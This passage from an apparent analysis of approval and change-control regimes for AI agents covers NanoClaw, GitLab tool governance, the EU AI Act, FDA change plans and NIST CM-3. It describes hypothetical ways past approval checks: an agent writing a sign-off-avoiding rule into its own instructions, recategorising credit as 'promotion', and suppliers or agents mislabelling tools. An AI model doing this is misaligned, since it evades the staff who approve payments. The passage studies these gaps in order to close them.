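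NanoClaw sends each request to an administrator of that agent, or to a more senior one if necessary. The administrator sees which agent is asking, the package names or the server's address, and the agent's reason. If NanoClaw can't find an eligible approver, the request fails immediately. As documented, the request doesn't list the server's tools, and package names can't include version numbers. The administrator is therefore approving a supplier more than a particular set of powers. If the supplier later adds `pay_to` to an existing tool, that change is not one of the two gated operations, so nobody gets a request.

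Letting the agent edit its memory and instructions without approval keeps the number of requests down, and these edits add no permissions. But they can do harm with the permissions the agent already has. The agent might write "offer store credit whenever a refund would need sign-off" into its standing instructions and then follow that instruction in every later session. NanoClaw keeps no approval record or version history for such edits, so a reviewer who found the sentence would have to work out from other evidence when and why it appeared. Keeping a history would take far less attention than approving each edit.

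GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, the documentation for a beta feature of its software-development platform, describes approval at the moment an agent uses a tool. GitLab sorts tools into those that read, write or delete. By default, tools that read run without a prompt, while tools that write or delete need the user's approval. Administrators can set any tool to "Always Allow", "Always Ask" or "Always Deny", and a project can make its group's rule stricter but not looser. The user sees the tool's name and a description of the action.

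If the refund agent ran under similar rules, `issue_refund` would be a writing tool both before and after it gained `pay_to`, so an administrator who had set it to "Always Allow" because refunds went only to the original card would have no reason to review that setting. The ontology edit would do less damage. If `issue_credit` were set to "Always Ask", moving store credit to "promotion" would not remove the need for approval, because the rule applies to the tool, not the business category. But GitLab's three modes have no threshold for amounts, so an employee would have to approve even a five-dollar credit.

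### Who classifies a new tool

GitLab doesn't specify who decides whether a new tool reads, writes or deletes. That decision matters because a tool in the "read" category runs silently by default. The documentation also gives conflicting defaults for tools that have no rule, first the default for their category and then "Always Allow". If the second is correct, a new tool that writes data could run without a prompt until someone noticed it.

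Suppliers have an incentive to describe their tools as harmless, and an agent trying to finish its task might too. A model could classify tools instead. Yan tested one that reads a tool's name, description and input schema. On 100 tools it had not seen before, it chose the same main action as human annotators 90% of the time. Yan then simulated a rule that blocked each category in turn. The model missed 14% of the tools in the blocked category. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced that to 11%, but raised the share of unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. The test set deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the error rate on ordinary tools may be lower. It could be higher if a supplier tries to deceive the model, which Yan did not test.

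L3M avoids guesswork for programs it runs itself because it can determine what access they use. It can determine much less about a remote service. If a refund tool contacts the payment company, L3M would probably detect only network access to an approved host, whether the company returns a balance or pays out money. For such tools, the retailer needs a person to assign the category and a rule that unclassified tools always require approval. An edit that expands what a tool can do should also reopen its classification, because the category was based on what the tool could do before.

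### "Substantial modification" in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act also requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, limits the term to changes made once a system is on the market or in use that the provider's original assessment did not foresee or plan. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter its intended purpose, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an analysis by the think tank CERRE.

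The refund agent probably isn't a high-risk system, because customer refunds don't clearly fall under any use the Act lists. If it isn't, the Act would not require a new assessment for `pay_to`, however much money it put at risk. The Act does list employment, so suppose the retailer also has an agent that ranks job applicants.

A tool edit lets this agent analyse applicants' video recordings. CERRE discusses a similar case in which a retailer adds video analysis, new data and a new use for the system. It concludes that these changes are likely to be substantial if the first assessment did not anticipate them. Applying that conclusion to the video tool alone is an interpretation, but a fairly safe one, because the tool adds both a new function and a new kind of evidence about applicants.

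An ontology edit that moves volunteer work out of "relevant experience" can push some applicants down the ranking even though the model and tools stay the same. The closest case in CERRE's analysis is a personnel department that changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off, and CERRE leaves open whether that is substantial. Whether the ontology edit is substantial is therefore also open to interpretation. The answer would depend on evidence such as whether the new ranking is less accurate for some groups of applicants.

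Providers can avoid reassessment for some changes by planning for them. The European Commission's *Article 43* exempts changes to systems that continue to learn, if the provider determined those changes at the first assessment and documented them. *Recital 128* describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". An agent that rewrites its tools might qualify, but a tool that adds a new function fits that wording poorly. The definition of substantial modification leaves more room, because it excludes any change planned for in the first assessment. CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to write that assessment. A plan that allowed "new tools as needed" would avoid reassessment, but it would give assessors little to evaluate in the first place.

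If the retailer bought the hiring agent and made a substantial modification to it, the retailer would become its provider under the Act and take on the provider's duties. CERRE considers the rules poorly suited to an agent that starts doing high-risk work on its own, because no company has chosen that purpose.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. It took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk obligations, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an information site's guide to the changes. The obligations will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classified by use, such as the hiring agent, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by product rules, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The Commission's online Article 43 carries a notice that its text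 predates the amendments, so a provider should check the amended wording before relying on the exemption. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification, which may settle some of these questions.

### Change plans for medical devices

Since 2022, section 515C of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed the maker of a medical device to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise future changes together with the device. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan, and changes that follow an authorised plan need no new submission. In its guidance for devices with AI, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

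Suppose a hospital uses an FDA-authorised agent that warns nurses when a patient is getting worse. A tool edit lets the agent read laboratory results. The maker's change control plan covers this edit only if it describes the new data source and how the maker will test it. An ontology edit then moves one symptom from "urgent" to "routine". This changes which patients trigger an alarm, so a plan that covers only retraining the model would not include it, though the maker might regard it as a correction to terminology. Both conclusions are interpretations that depend on the plan's wording. If a change falls outside the plan, the maker must determine under the ordinary rules whether the change needs a new submission.

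### Configuration control in NIST SP 800-53

NIST SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. US federal agencies use it, and other organisations can adopt it. Under CM-3, its control on configuration changes, an organisation decides which types of change to control. It then reviews each proposed change of those types, considering the security and privacy effects, and records both its decision and what it carried out. A related control, CM-5, restricts who can make changes.

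Unlike the two legal tests, these controls could apply to the refund agent. If the retailer adopted them and listed tool definitions as a controlled type, `pay_to` would need a review before it took effect, and the retailer would have to hold back the payment company's update until then. Moving store credit to "promotion" would need a review only if the list also included the ontology. CM-3 leaves that list to the organisation, so treating an ontology as part of a system's configuration is an interpretation, though a reasonable one wherever approval software reads the ontology. A retailer that thinks of its categories as accounting data could easily leave them out.
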